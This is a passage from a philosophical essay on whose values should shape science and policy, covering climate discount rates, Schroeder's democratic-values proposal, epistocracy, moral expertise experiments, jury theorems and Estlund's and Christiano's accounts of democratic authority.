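Inductive risk is about how sure to be of a claim, but values can also enter earlier, when researchers define what they will measure. Schroeder's *Democratic Values* gives an example from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which measures how much health people lose to each disease. The researchers wanted to keep measurement separate from advocacy. One of their leading results in 1996 was that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11 percent of the world's disease burden.

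To get this figure, they gave less weight to future losses of health than to present ones, and more weight to health in the middle years of life than in infancy or old age. Without these adjustments, the share falls from 10.5 percent to 5.6 percent. They acknowledged that both adjustments were value judgements and later dropped them. Schroeder thinks they had defensible reasons for the adjustments.

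Jeffrey's remedy doesn't help here. The researchers could attach a probability to the 10.5 percent, but they would still have used those weights to define the quantity. They could publish the figure both ways, and they did calculate the alternative. But Schroeder has counted more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the study's results. Even ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions.

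### The discount rate

A single value judgement of this kind has dominated the economics of climate change. To compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage it prevents later, economists need a discount rate, the annual rate at which future benefits lose value in the calculation. A common way to choose one is the Ramsey rule, named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

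> r = δ + η × g

- r is the discount rate.
- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a person's well-being counts for each year further off it is.
- η (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

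The Ramsey rule combines two reasons for discounting. People may care less about what happens later, and people who live later will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Ramsey thought the first reason was "ethically indefensible".

In a 2006 review for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern called for large and early cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus chose very different numbers, and his models favoured a more gradual start.

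| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.73 |

The present value of 1,000 in damage 100 years from now is 1,000 / (1 + r)^100, where r is the annual discount rate. On Stern's numbers, it's worth paying more than fifty times as much today to prevent the same damage.

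Only the growth rate, g, is a forecast. Replacing Stern's g with Nordhaus's, and changing nothing else, lowers the $249 to $125. Replacing only η lowers it to $70, and replacing only δ lowers it to $63. Better forecasts of growth would therefore leave most of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus.

Stern saw no good reason to count people's suffering for less because they were born later. He set δ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus didn't want to impose an ethical view of his own, so he chose δ and η to match the returns people actually get on investments. He also argued that if ordinary investments earn 5.5 percent, putting money into them would leave our descendants better off than spending it on a climate project that earns less.

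That argument is strong if someone will actually invest the money and give it to the people climate change harms. Otherwise, it doesn't help them much that they could have been compensated. Market returns are also evidence of how living people trade off their own present and future, and people not yet born don't take part in the market. Nordhaus starts with an observation, but to get a discount rate for policy he needs the premise that governments *ought* to weigh future generations as investors do. Tyson's research on moral codes needed a similar premise.

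Caring about fairness doesn't always support Stern's position either. The economist Partha Dasgupta criticised him for setting η at only 1, which shows little concern for inequality. A higher η gives more weight to the poor, but it also gives less weight to our descendants if they will be richer than we are.

Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median recommended discount rate was 2 percent, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. They disagreed more about how to arrive at a rate, and most didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. This much agreement is surprising after such a bitter dispute, and it suggests that neither Stern's rate nor Nordhaus's is typical. But the experts were people who study discounting, and their agreement doesn't show that other people should accept their view of what we owe to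 future generations.

Governments have chosen different discount rates. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, the rate starts at 3.5 percent. The Treasury reached this figure with a version of the Ramsey rule, adding 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 percent for growth (2 percent growth times an η of 1). The rate falls to 3 percent after 30 years and 2.5 percent after 75, so $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $51 today.

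In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in 2003 to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, based on market returns. It lowered the main rate to 2 percent in November 2023, after interest rates had fallen for years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to restore its 2003 guidance. A benefit of $1,000 that arrives 100 years from now is worth $138 today at a constant 2 percent, $52 at 3 percent and $1.15 at 7 percent.

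### Whose values to use

Schroeder thinks that when analysts can't avoid values, disclosing them is often not enough. Readers can see what follows if a researcher counts a non-consensual kiss as sexual assault, but hardly any of them could work out the combined effect of ten choices in a statistical model, so for them disclosure is only a warning. Few people have the time to look for scientists who share their values instead. And if environmentalists and industrialists each had their own science, both sides could blame every disagreement on values, including those caused by bad research.

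Schroeder proposes that scientists use the public's values for their headline results and put analyses based on other values in an appendix. Surveys or citizens' deliberations could identify the public's values. Somebody would then have to "launder" them, correcting views that depend on factual mistakes, and "filter" out illegitimate ones such as racism. He would give this work mostly to scientific societies, so that each researcher needn't run her own poll. He argues that a person whose view loses in a fair procedure still had a say in the result, which she wouldn't have if scientists relied on their private opinions.

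Schroeder admits that this is more convincing for public decisions than for private ones. In his example, Sally is unusually afraid of health risks, and a study that uses the public's attitude to risk finds a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks she should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably refuse to spray it in her own garden until she sees an analysis based on her lower tolerance for risk.

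The proposal could also require scientists to advocate policies they strongly disagree with, as Schroeder (2016) noted in *Using Democratic Values in Science*.

### Wolves and bison

*Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* raises two objections, both with cases from Montana. One is that the public may be too divided to have shared values. Many hunters and ranchers near Yellowstone National Park see wolves as rivals and a danger to cattle, while wolf-watchers see them as individuals that deserve respect. In 2021 the elected legislature ordered a reduction in the state's wolf population, and a commission appointed by the elected governor relaxed the hunting rules. The models behind such decisions treat wolves as interchangeable, so the death of a healthy pack leader counts the same as that of a sickly, low-ranking one. The commission held crowded public hearings, but the two sides still distrusted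 each other and the outcome.

Schroeder partly answers this by saying that a public split into two camps may have two sets of democratic values. Ecologists could then publish one analysis that counts only the number of wolves and another that counts the damage to packs. This seems better than pretending there is a consensus, but it gives up one of the main attractions of his proposal, that good science would give a single answer. The losers' anger also doesn't obviously show that a fair procedure has failed, because Schroeder claims that they have reason to accept the result, and many people don't accept things they have reason to accept.

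The other objection is that majorities can ignore minorities for a long time. In 1908 the US government founded the National Bison Range on land it had taken from the Flathead Reservation, and it kept the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes out of the herd's management. According to Qĺispé oral history, a man named Little Falcon Robe had brought orphaned calves to the reservation, which helped save the bison. Government ecologists advised on the refuge, and officials answered to Congress and consulted the public, but the tribes regained control only after a law passed in 2020.

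Schroeder would filter out the racism in this history and might give the tribes' values extra weight. *Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* replies that people seldom state racist motives openly, and that he doesn't explain how the extra weight would work or why a majority would agree to it. These criticisms are fair, because his proposal is supposed to guide actual scientists. They are weaker objections to the idea that scientists should look beyond their own values, since Montana's scientists are unlikely to have served the tribes better by consulting only themselves.

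### When scientists may overrule the public

In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder argues that scientists should reject public values that deny citizens' equality. Suppose the public wants researchers who study a drug's side effects to believe white patients' reports of pain and doubt black patients' reports. Schroeder thinks the researchers must refuse. In his view, majorities have authority only because citizens are equals, so they can't use that authority to deny that equality. He doesn't think a serious moral error is enough reason to overrule the public. If it were, different scientists would overrule the public on different issues, and their own values would again shape the results.

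This rule gives scientists much less of a veto than many of them would like. Schroeder accepts that giving little weight to animal welfare may be a grave mistake, but doing so doesn't undermine equality between citizens. An ecologist who followed his proposal would therefore have to use the public's view of wolves, even if she was sure it was wrong.

Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* objects that scientists may be no better than the public at telling which values conflict with the foundations of democracy. The history of the bison supports this. William Hornaday, a zoo director and leading founder of the bison range, once exhibited a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in the primate house of the Bronx Zoo. When critics called this racist, he said he was only being scientific.

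### Scientists as civil servants

Hilligardt, in *Science as Public Service*, questions an assumption behind the search for the public's values, that each value judgement in research needs democratic approval. Officials regularly make such judgements when they have to make vague goals specific, as Sunstein noted, or choose between conflicting ones. This differs from the traditional view that politicians decide on goals and civil servants carry them out neutrally, much as scientists are supposed to supply neutral facts. Hilligardt argues that we should ask whether the institution is legitimate, rather than each judgement made inside it. Scientists may then go against the public's expressed views if their role requires it and they keep to the principles of a public institution.

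She points out that Western democracies once gave politicians much tighter control of the civil service. Politicians handed out posts to relatives and protégés, and frequent changes of staff and instructions made government inefficient. Reformers gave officials more independence so that they would serve the public better. By analogy, a health agency that polled the public before choosing each threshold might serve it worse than one that had a clear task and used its own judgement.

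This is probably closer to how good agencies work than Schroeder's proposal is. It would also let an ecologist count the damage to wolf packs even if most voters didn't care about it, provided that her agency's task was broad enough. But it would then matter a great deal who defines the task and who can correct the agency. The discount rate is an example. Treasury officials can choose a value for δ without a referendum, and ministers can tell them to change it, but people who will be alive in a century can't, although the choice affects them most.

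## Whether experts know better than the public what is worth pursuing

Treasury officials know more than most voters about growth and interest rates. It's less clear that they know better how much the people of the next century should count. If they did, there would be something to say for epistocracy, which means rule by those who know more, or votes weighted by knowledge. (The philosopher David Estlund, who gave epistocracy its name, thinks that knowing better wouldn't give anyone a right to rule, but that is a separate objection.)

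### The case against voters

In book 6 of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democracy to a ship. The owner, who stands for the people, is bigger and stronger than everyone else aboard, but he is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about sailing. The sailors, who stand for politicians, quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They drug or persuade the owner, take the helm and help themselves to the stores. A navigator, who stands for the philosopher, must study the stars and the winds, but the sailors call anyone who does so a useless stargazer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* explains the argument behind the comparison, which is that most people can't think well about difficult political issues, but politicians have to appeal to them to win office, so the winners are experts in manipulation.

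The English philosopher Renford Bambrough replied in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but somebody else decides which port to sail to. Plato wouldn't have accepted this, because he thought philosophers knew what was good and therefore where the ship should go. But his comparison of philosophers to navigators doesn't support that belief, since real navigators don't know where a ship should go.

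John Stuart Mill wanted every rational adult to have a vote, but he wanted some to have more votes than others. In a pamphlet of 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer, a doctor or a clergyman. He thought the judgement of a wiser or morally better person was worth more, and he used education and occupation as rough signs of wisdom. Estlund's "demographic objection" is that educated people may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Almost all the lawyers and clergymen of Mill's England, for example, were men with comfortable incomes, who could know plenty of political economy and still misjudge what mattered to a factory worker.

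The best-known recent epistocrat is the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins his summary in the Los Angeles Times (2016) with incentives. If a philanthropist offered you $10 million for passing an introductory economics exam, you would probably study for it. You wouldn't bother for a one-in-100-million chance of the same prize, because that chance is worth ten cents. Brennan thinks voters have as little reason to study, since one vote hardly ever changes a result.

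The surveys fit this explanation. Somin, in *Democracy and Political Ignorance*, reports that a few weeks before the 2014 elections, only 38 percent of Americans knew that Democrats controlled the Senate. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, cites findings that voters punish politicians for bad weather. He would therefore give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or let only those people vote. Another of his schemes would pick 10,000 citizens at random before each election and let them vote after some training.

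In a critical review of Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that between a third and two thirds of people get significant political questions wrong, but says this doesn't show that they vote on bad information. Hardly anyone knows what is in their toothpaste, and people manage by relying on others who do. Voters can likewise follow a party or a well-informed friend. Brennan allows that someone who knows nothing about the candidates may vote competently by copying her clever sister, and that a voter exam couldn't easily detect this.

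An exam might also pick the wrong people. Brennan calls the politically active "hooligans", who know a fair amount and use it to defend their own side. *Against Epistocracy* uses this against him, citing the strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism and how often social scientists disagree. *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there is no way to identify competent voters. That may be too strong, since a test could at least screen out people who know nothing, though some of those who passed could still vote badly.

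### Ignorance of facts and mistakes about values

Nearly all of Brennan's evidence concerns voters' knowledge of facts. Asking voters who controls the Senate doesn't show whether they care about the right things. In his blog post *Democratic Ignorance, Elitism, and How I'm a Populist*, Brennan says that voters "sort of mean well", because they vote for what they take to be the national good. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Brennan relies on, argues that voters are wrong about which economic policies will promote their ends. If that's right, voters are choosing bad means, but neither Brennan nor Caplan has given a reason to doubt their ends.

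It's easy to confuse knowing what a policy will do with knowing whether it is worth doing. Brennan notes that well-informed voters tend to support free trade and badly informed ones don't, whatever their race, income or gender. Economists can tell a voter that a tariff on steel will probably make the country poorer. She might believe them and still want the tariff because she thinks keeping a steel town alive is worth higher prices. An economics exam can test whether she understands the tariff's effects, but not whether she is right to accept them.

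The political scientist Scott Althaus has a method that separates the effect of knowledge on policy views from the effect of demographics fairly well. Researchers ask people about policies, test their political knowledge and record traits such as age, income and race. They then estimate how views change with knowledge among otherwise similar people, and predict what the whole public would want if everyone were fully informed. Brennan calls these predictions "enlightened preferences" and suggests that a government might follow them instead of the actual vote. Althaus found that they differ systematically from what the public wants now.

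The right test of whether people's values need correcting, as well as their knowledge, would be to change what they know and nothing else about them. The method instead compares different people, and those who follow politics closely may care about different things from neighbours of the same age and income. Some of the gap that looks like an effect of information could therefore be a difference in values. Even a perfect version would show only what informed citizens want, not whether anyone knows better than they do.

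### Whether there are moral experts

Moral philosophers seem the most likely to know better than the public what is worth pursuing, but for much of the twentieth century, leading ones denied that they did. A. J. Ayer called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer disagreed in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972).

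Singer's example is someone wondering whether to eat meat. She needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers treat them, and what a vegetarian diet would do to her health and to the world's food supply. She has to decide which of these facts are relevant and combine them with her moral views, while allowing for the possibility that she just likes meat. This is difficult. Singer concluded that someone who is used to moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time will reach a well-founded answer more often than someone who lacks both.

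Gilbert Ryle had said that telling right from wrong is a matter of caring rather than knowing, so being honest doesn't make a man an expert at anything. Singer replied that caring isn't enough when values conflict. If a rich man overpays you, you might tell him or give the extra money to famine relief, and a good person has to think about which to do.

This is a good case for expertise in working out what one's values imply, but a weaker one for expertise about the values themselves, because Singer's careful thinker combines the facts with "whatever moral views" she already holds. In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes much of his work as showing people that their moral beliefs don't fit together. Most of us think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but we don't condemn people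 for not saving a child abroad when they could do it for the same money. Singer admits that such an argument only offers a choice, because someone could also make her beliefs consistent by deciding that it's fine to let the child drown.

Hardly anyone would choose that, so these arguments can be powerful. But the philosopher's training supplies the inconsistency, and the conviction that the child must be saved is one that nearly everybody had already. Philosophers' own opinions follow a similar line. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a global survey, found that the vast majority of philosophers believe in moral expertise. They widely agree that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, and are more divided over whether philosophers are also better at judging them. (They aren't disinterested witnesses.)

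Even if some people are better judges of what is worth pursuing, the rest of us would still have to identify them. We can't wait to see whether their judgements prove correct, as we can with forecasts, and anyone who already knew which judgements were correct would have less need of an expert. We also can't rely on qualifications alone, because equally qualified Kantians and utilitarians disagree about fundamental matters.

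It is possible to get some feedback on who judges well what is worth pursuing. If people who follow a friend's advice about their marriages and careers keep ending up happier and kinder, the friend is probably wise about such things. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that hospital ethicists can be experts who give real moral advice, but names the lack of good feedback as a central obstacle to developing that expertise. Good feedback is even harder to get on public goals. For example, nobody will ever observe whether Stern or Nordhaus was right about how much future people matter.

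### Testing philosophers

Psychologists can at least check for one kind of mistake. If someone's judgement of a case depends on something that plainly doesn't matter, such as which of two cases she read first, the judgement isn't reliable. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested professional philosophers for this mistake in two studies. The earlier one, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

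Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave expertise a better chance to make a difference in a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem, which most of the philosophers already knew. In "Switch", you save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one person. In "Push", you save the five by shoving a hiker in front of it. The two acts got the same moral rating from 24 percent of those who read Switch first and 45 percent of those who read Push first. Some participants got a version called "Drop", in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, and the order mattered there too.

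The philosophers shifted at least as much as the other academics. Professors who specialised in ethics shifted more than the other philosophers, from 26 to 56 percent compared with from 42 to 52 percent, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless you act. You can save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read the options described by how many people would be saved, and others by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 percent preferred the gamble in the "saved" version and 79 percent in the "die" version. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Claiming expertise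 on the problem or having had a stable opinion about it beforehand didn't reduce it either.

One of the earlier findings was not replicated. In 2012, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, a general principle that it's worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Acceptance was 62 percent with one order and 46 percent with the other. In the later study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, which is no real difference. Philosophers' principles may therefore be steadier than their reactions to cases.

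Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only one, which involved a choice between a gamble and a sure thing, clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople were also affected by a simpler one, in which the last line of a story about a shark mentions either the five swimmers who will be saved or the fisherman who will be killed. This could be an advantage for philosophers, but Wiegmann has said that the result for that story would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Overall, the two groups' susceptibility to framing didn't differ significantly.

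The experiments tested quick reactions to short stories, while Singer's case was about people who gather information and argue at length. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on reasoning problems and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. So the experiments don't refute Singer, but they weaken the idea that philosophers simply see moral facts more clearly than other people, which is closer to what Plato's argument needs. They also give no reason to think the public sees those facts any better.

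### Condorcet's jury theorem

A crowd might know better than an expert even if none of its members do. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic result of this kind in 1785. Suppose *n* people (an odd number) vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person votes sincerely and has the same probability *p* of being right, and the votes are statistically independent, so that knowing how one person's error went tells you nothing about anyone else's. Then

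> P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are is 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, already better than any one of them.

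| Voters | Majority right if each has p = 0.6 | Majority right if each has p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If voters judge independently and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 percent, which seems to be a mistake.) But if voters are even slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them pushes the majority's chance of being right toward zero. Brennan thinks this is true of real voters on economic questions, because their errors lean the same way and don't cancel out.

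The assumption that voters err independently is just as doubtful. If a million voters all watch the same television station and vote as it recommends, they are no more reliable than the station. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions of independence and competence are in tension. Voters who share evidence can be independent only in the sense that their remaining errors are unrelated once that evidence is taken into account. But when the evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong.

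For example, suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in ten, and each voter is right with probability 0.7 on the other nine and 0.3 on that one. A single voter is right 66 percent of the time. A huge crowd is right about 90 percent of the time, because it nearly always gets the nine right and the misleading one wrong. In a revised theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), large crowds are likewise fallible but still better than small groups. This is a more believable defence of democracy than Condorcet's, and it makes public education and debate matter, since they can improve the evidence everyone shares.

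Neither theorem by itself favours the public over experts. Eleven experts who are each right with probability 0.8 will have a correct majority about 99 percent of the time, slightly better than the 101 ordinary voters. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make this point about proposals to let the public choose the norms that AI systems follow. They add that people often turn to democracy because they doubt that moral questions have correct answers, but the theorem applies only if such answers exist.

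On a realist view such as Raz's, a question like how much wolves matter could have a correct answer. We would then need to know whether *p*, the probability that a person answers correctly, is above or below one half. Estimating *p* takes a record of correct and incorrect moral judgements, which we also lacked when trying to find a moral expert. People's judgements are probably even less independent here than on factual questions, because people who grow up in the same society absorb the same moral errors. Large majorities were once confidently wrong about slavery and women's rights, as were most educated people of the time.

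### Landemore's argument from diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies less on the number of people than on the differences between them. Her example in *Democratic Reason* (2013) is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury gradually realizes that the evidence against a murder suspect is weak. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade. Another has noticed marks on a witness's nose, which suggest that she wears glasses and may not have had them on when she saw the murder. Twelve people as clever as the cleverest juror, but all with the same background, might have missed both points.

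Landemore supports this with a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which problem-solvers with different methods take turns searching for the best of many possible solutions. Each starts where the last one stopped and continues until its method finds nothing better. The best individual solvers often use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, so under certain conditions a random group does better than a group of the best. Landemore adds that we can't predict what problems a country will face, so we can't pick the useful kinds of diversity in advance, and the safest course is to include everyone.

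The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. It assumes that whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on the group's answer. A big enough random group will include all those people. The "best" group consists of copies of a single top solver, and a copy can't help when the original is stuck. Brennan objected that proving theorems about imaginary democracies can't show how well real ones decide. Both criticisms of the theorem seem fair, but they do less to weaken the point about the jury, which is plausible without any mathematics.

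For the choice of goals, a more serious limitation is that Hong and Page's solvers all rank the solutions in the same way. When one of them finds an improvement, the rest agree that it is one. Landemore's jurors likewise all want a correct verdict, and what they contribute is facts. If the county's residents had to choose between four lives and 300,000 hours of driving, a diverse group would probably think of a third option sooner, which is worth a lot. But the diversity would also include different views of what a life is worth, and no solver's method can turn those into a single ranking. (With three or more options, majorities may not produce a consistent ranking at all.)

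### Knowing where the shoe pinches

The public does have one clear advantage, which is firsthand knowledge of its own problems. John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Officials who never take the bus may not know that the last one leaves before the hospital's evening shift ends. Any sensible goal for a society has to take account of how people's lives are going, so everyone has some of the knowledge needed to choose it.

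Some historical evidence suggests that experts don't know better than the public what is worth pursuing. The encyclopedia article on democracy reports that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Christiano points out that nineteenth-century European states, where educated and propertied men ruled and claimed to act for everybody, had famines and violently suppressed workers' rights. These cases are imperfect evidence about knowledge, because the people in charge may have known what workers and black citizens needed and not cared. The European states were also at an earlier stage of development, as Christiano acknowledges.

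People also misjudge their own interests. Steingrüber and Baum mention voters who seem to choose against theirs, with Brexit and Donald Trump as examples, but such voters are not necessarily mistaken. A person who voted for Brexit expecting to be poorer, because she thought self-government was worth it, misjudged her interests only if income is her only interest. Smoking is a clearer case, since most smokers say they regret having started. Even there, the best evidence of the mistake comes from the smokers. A doctor could have told them at sixteen what cigarettes do to the lungs, but they found out for themselves how much they would mind.

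This kind of knowledge is limited, because setting a society's goals requires weighing one person's interests against another's. A rancher near Yellowstone who knows what it is like to lose a calf to wolves may have no idea what the wolves mean to anyone else.

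## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose one person near Yellowstone knows what the wolves mean to everyone who lives there and weighs all their interests correctly. Suppose she is also right about the discount rate and about how many hours of driving a life is worth. Any government would be foolish not to ask her opinion. But her knowledge doesn't settle whether she may decide these matters for everyone else and have the police enforce her decisions.

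### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that she may not. In a chapter of the book called *Truth and Despotism*, he divides the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. The people who know better ought to rule.

Estlund grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. Judgement about right and wrong depends partly on upbringing and education, so it would be surprising if everyone judged equally well. People can deserve equal respect without being equally wise. But he denies that the wiser people therefore ought to rule. His reply is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that you need an operation, but she has the right to operate mainly because you have agreed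 to it. Most people have never agreed to obey their government, so a ruler who knows best still needs some other justification.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He has a point. Estlund has shown that knowing best doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule, but outnumbering people doesn't either. Estlund needs a principle that rules out Caplan's answer without also ruling out majority voting.

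Estlund's principle is the general acceptability requirement:

*Nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over other people without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.*

Authority here means the moral power to oblige people to do something by telling them to, while legitimacy is about enforcement. If a tax law has authority, you ought to pay because the law requires it, and if it is legitimate, the state may punish you for not paying. Caplan's suspicion that the requirement came close to a circular defence of democracy seems wrong, because the requirement doesn't mention voting and would allow rule by the wise if no qualified person could object.

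Estlund's best argument for the requirement is about religion. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, believers in the true religion could rule over everyone else, including people who have no idea that the religion is true. Estlund concludes that even if the pope has a "pipeline to God's will", nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The example is persuasive, though perhaps partly because few readers can imagine being sure which religion is true.

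### Who counts as qualified

No justification could meet the requirement if every objection counted, since a Nazi will reject anything based on equality. Estlund therefore disregards objections from people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race should rule the others. Other people's objections count even when mistaken. He gives no full list of whose objections count, and says he will draw the line as his argument requires.

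Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, considers Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. Officials could correct for the race, sex and religion of graduates, but graduates might also share harmful biases that no one has discovered yet, just as people in earlier periods wouldn't have thought to check for those three. Estlund argues that someone can suspect such biases without being crazy or vicious, so she can refuse to accept graduates as better judges than she is. He doesn't claim that the biases exist. He thinks some qualified person could raise a similar objection to any other group of proposed rulers.

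A qualified person might object to democracy too. Estlund replies that unequal voting needs more justification than equal voting, because Mill's scheme permanently ranks a citizen below certain other people, while majority rule only makes her lose particular votes. He still has to justify majority rule, and he doesn't think its fairness is enough. Flipping a coin between two policies is also perfectly fair, since it gives everyone the same influence, namely none. If we would rather vote, it's presumably because we expect people's opinions to be better than chance.

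Estlund compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer who thinks the jury made a mistake may not release the prisoner, and a vigilante may not punish someone the jury acquitted. He thinks even mistaken verdicts bind people because trials have some tendency to convict only the guilty. We wouldn't owe the same respect to a court that decided at random. In his view, a law that taxes a person somewhat too heavily can bind her for the same reason, if it came from a democratic process that all qualified people can recognise as better than chance.

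Most citizens, however, never agreed to any of this. Estlund answers that it would sometimes be wrong to refuse. Suppose a neighbour who has often helped you asks you to help clean his garage under his direction. If it would be wrong to say no, Estlund thinks you are under his authority whether you say yes or not. He accepts that the neighbour couldn't take your car on the same grounds. The example is doubtful, because many people would say that you ought to agree to help but have no duty to follow the neighbour's instructions until you have agreed.

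A more serious difficulty is that qualified people might not all accept that democracy does better than chance. Brennan thinks that voters do worse than chance on economic questions. If an unproven suspicion about graduates is enough to block Mill's scheme, Brennan's suspicion about voters, which some survey evidence supports, seems enough to block democracy. The philosopher David Copp and several other critics have raised versions of this objection. If it succeeds, nobody may rule, including Brennan's well-informed voters, because Estlund's default is that people have no authority over one another.

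Copp also pointed out that he rejects the acceptability requirement. Estlund agrees that the requirement applies to itself, so a single qualified objection would make it unusable. He replies that people who reject it aren't qualified, and he gives a reason for what might otherwise sound like cheating. If Mary thinks we owe no acceptable justification to anyone who is mistaken about anything, she is wrong about who deserves a justification. That is the most basic question the requirement deals with, so it seems fair to discount her objection. Copp's objection is harder to discount, because he doesn't share Mary's contempt for people who make mistakes. Estlund admits that he hasn't proved the requirement. He calls it a "provisional leap" and compares it to early Darwinism, which was worth pursuing before anyone had good evidence of how parents pass on their traits.

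### Equality that people can see

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) bases his defence of democracy on the idea that everyone's interests matter equally, rather than on what qualified people could accept. People disagree about what this idea requires, and all of them are biased, because they understand their own lives much better than other people's. So no policy will look like equal treatment to everybody, but everyone can see whether they have an equal vote. Christiano calls this public equality, and he thinks that people have a basic interest in it, because they need to see that their society treats them as equals. He also thinks it explains why people who lose a vote should obey the result, since someone who refuses to pay a tax because she thinks it unjust is putting her own judgement above everyone else's.

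The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that an autocrat who brought about just outcomes would achieve public equality too. Christiano answers that the autocrat's subjects would have no good reason to believe that their interests counted equally, because they would know that everyone is biased and would have no say in what the autocrat does.

Christiano's argument works well against an autocrat but less well against Mill. Estlund (2009) points out in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality* that a government could give graduates extra votes because it thought their judgement was better, without suggesting that other people's interests mattered less. Christiano replies that people disagree about who is competent, so those with fewer votes would have good reason to suspect that the government had discounted their interests. That's plausible, given how governments have often treated people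 who couldn't vote. But someone with fewer votes might suspect only that the graduates will make mistakes, while Christiano's argument depends on her suspecting that they are biased against her.

Christiano also objects to Estlund's requirement. Suppose some citizens think stem-cell research kills people, because it destroys embryos, and others think banning it would let patients suffer needlessly. If nobody may pass a law based on the belief that embryos are people, those who hold this belief must live in a society that, as they see it, permits murder. Christiano doesn't see why this is any less oppressive than living under a ban one rejects. Estlund had already answered a similar argument about jobs by arguing that a law making employers hire strictly on qualifications coerces employers, whereas the absence of such a law doesn't coerce the people who wanted it. This is a real difference,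 although it is smaller if the state pays for the stem-cell research out of everyone's taxes.

### Authority as a service

Raz thought that knowing better sometimes does give people authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the point of authority is to serve the people under it. His main condition is that someone has authority over you if following her instructions would make you better at acting on the reasons that already apply to you than deciding for yourself would. You should then follow her instructions instead of weighing the reasons again, because otherwise you would lose the benefit.

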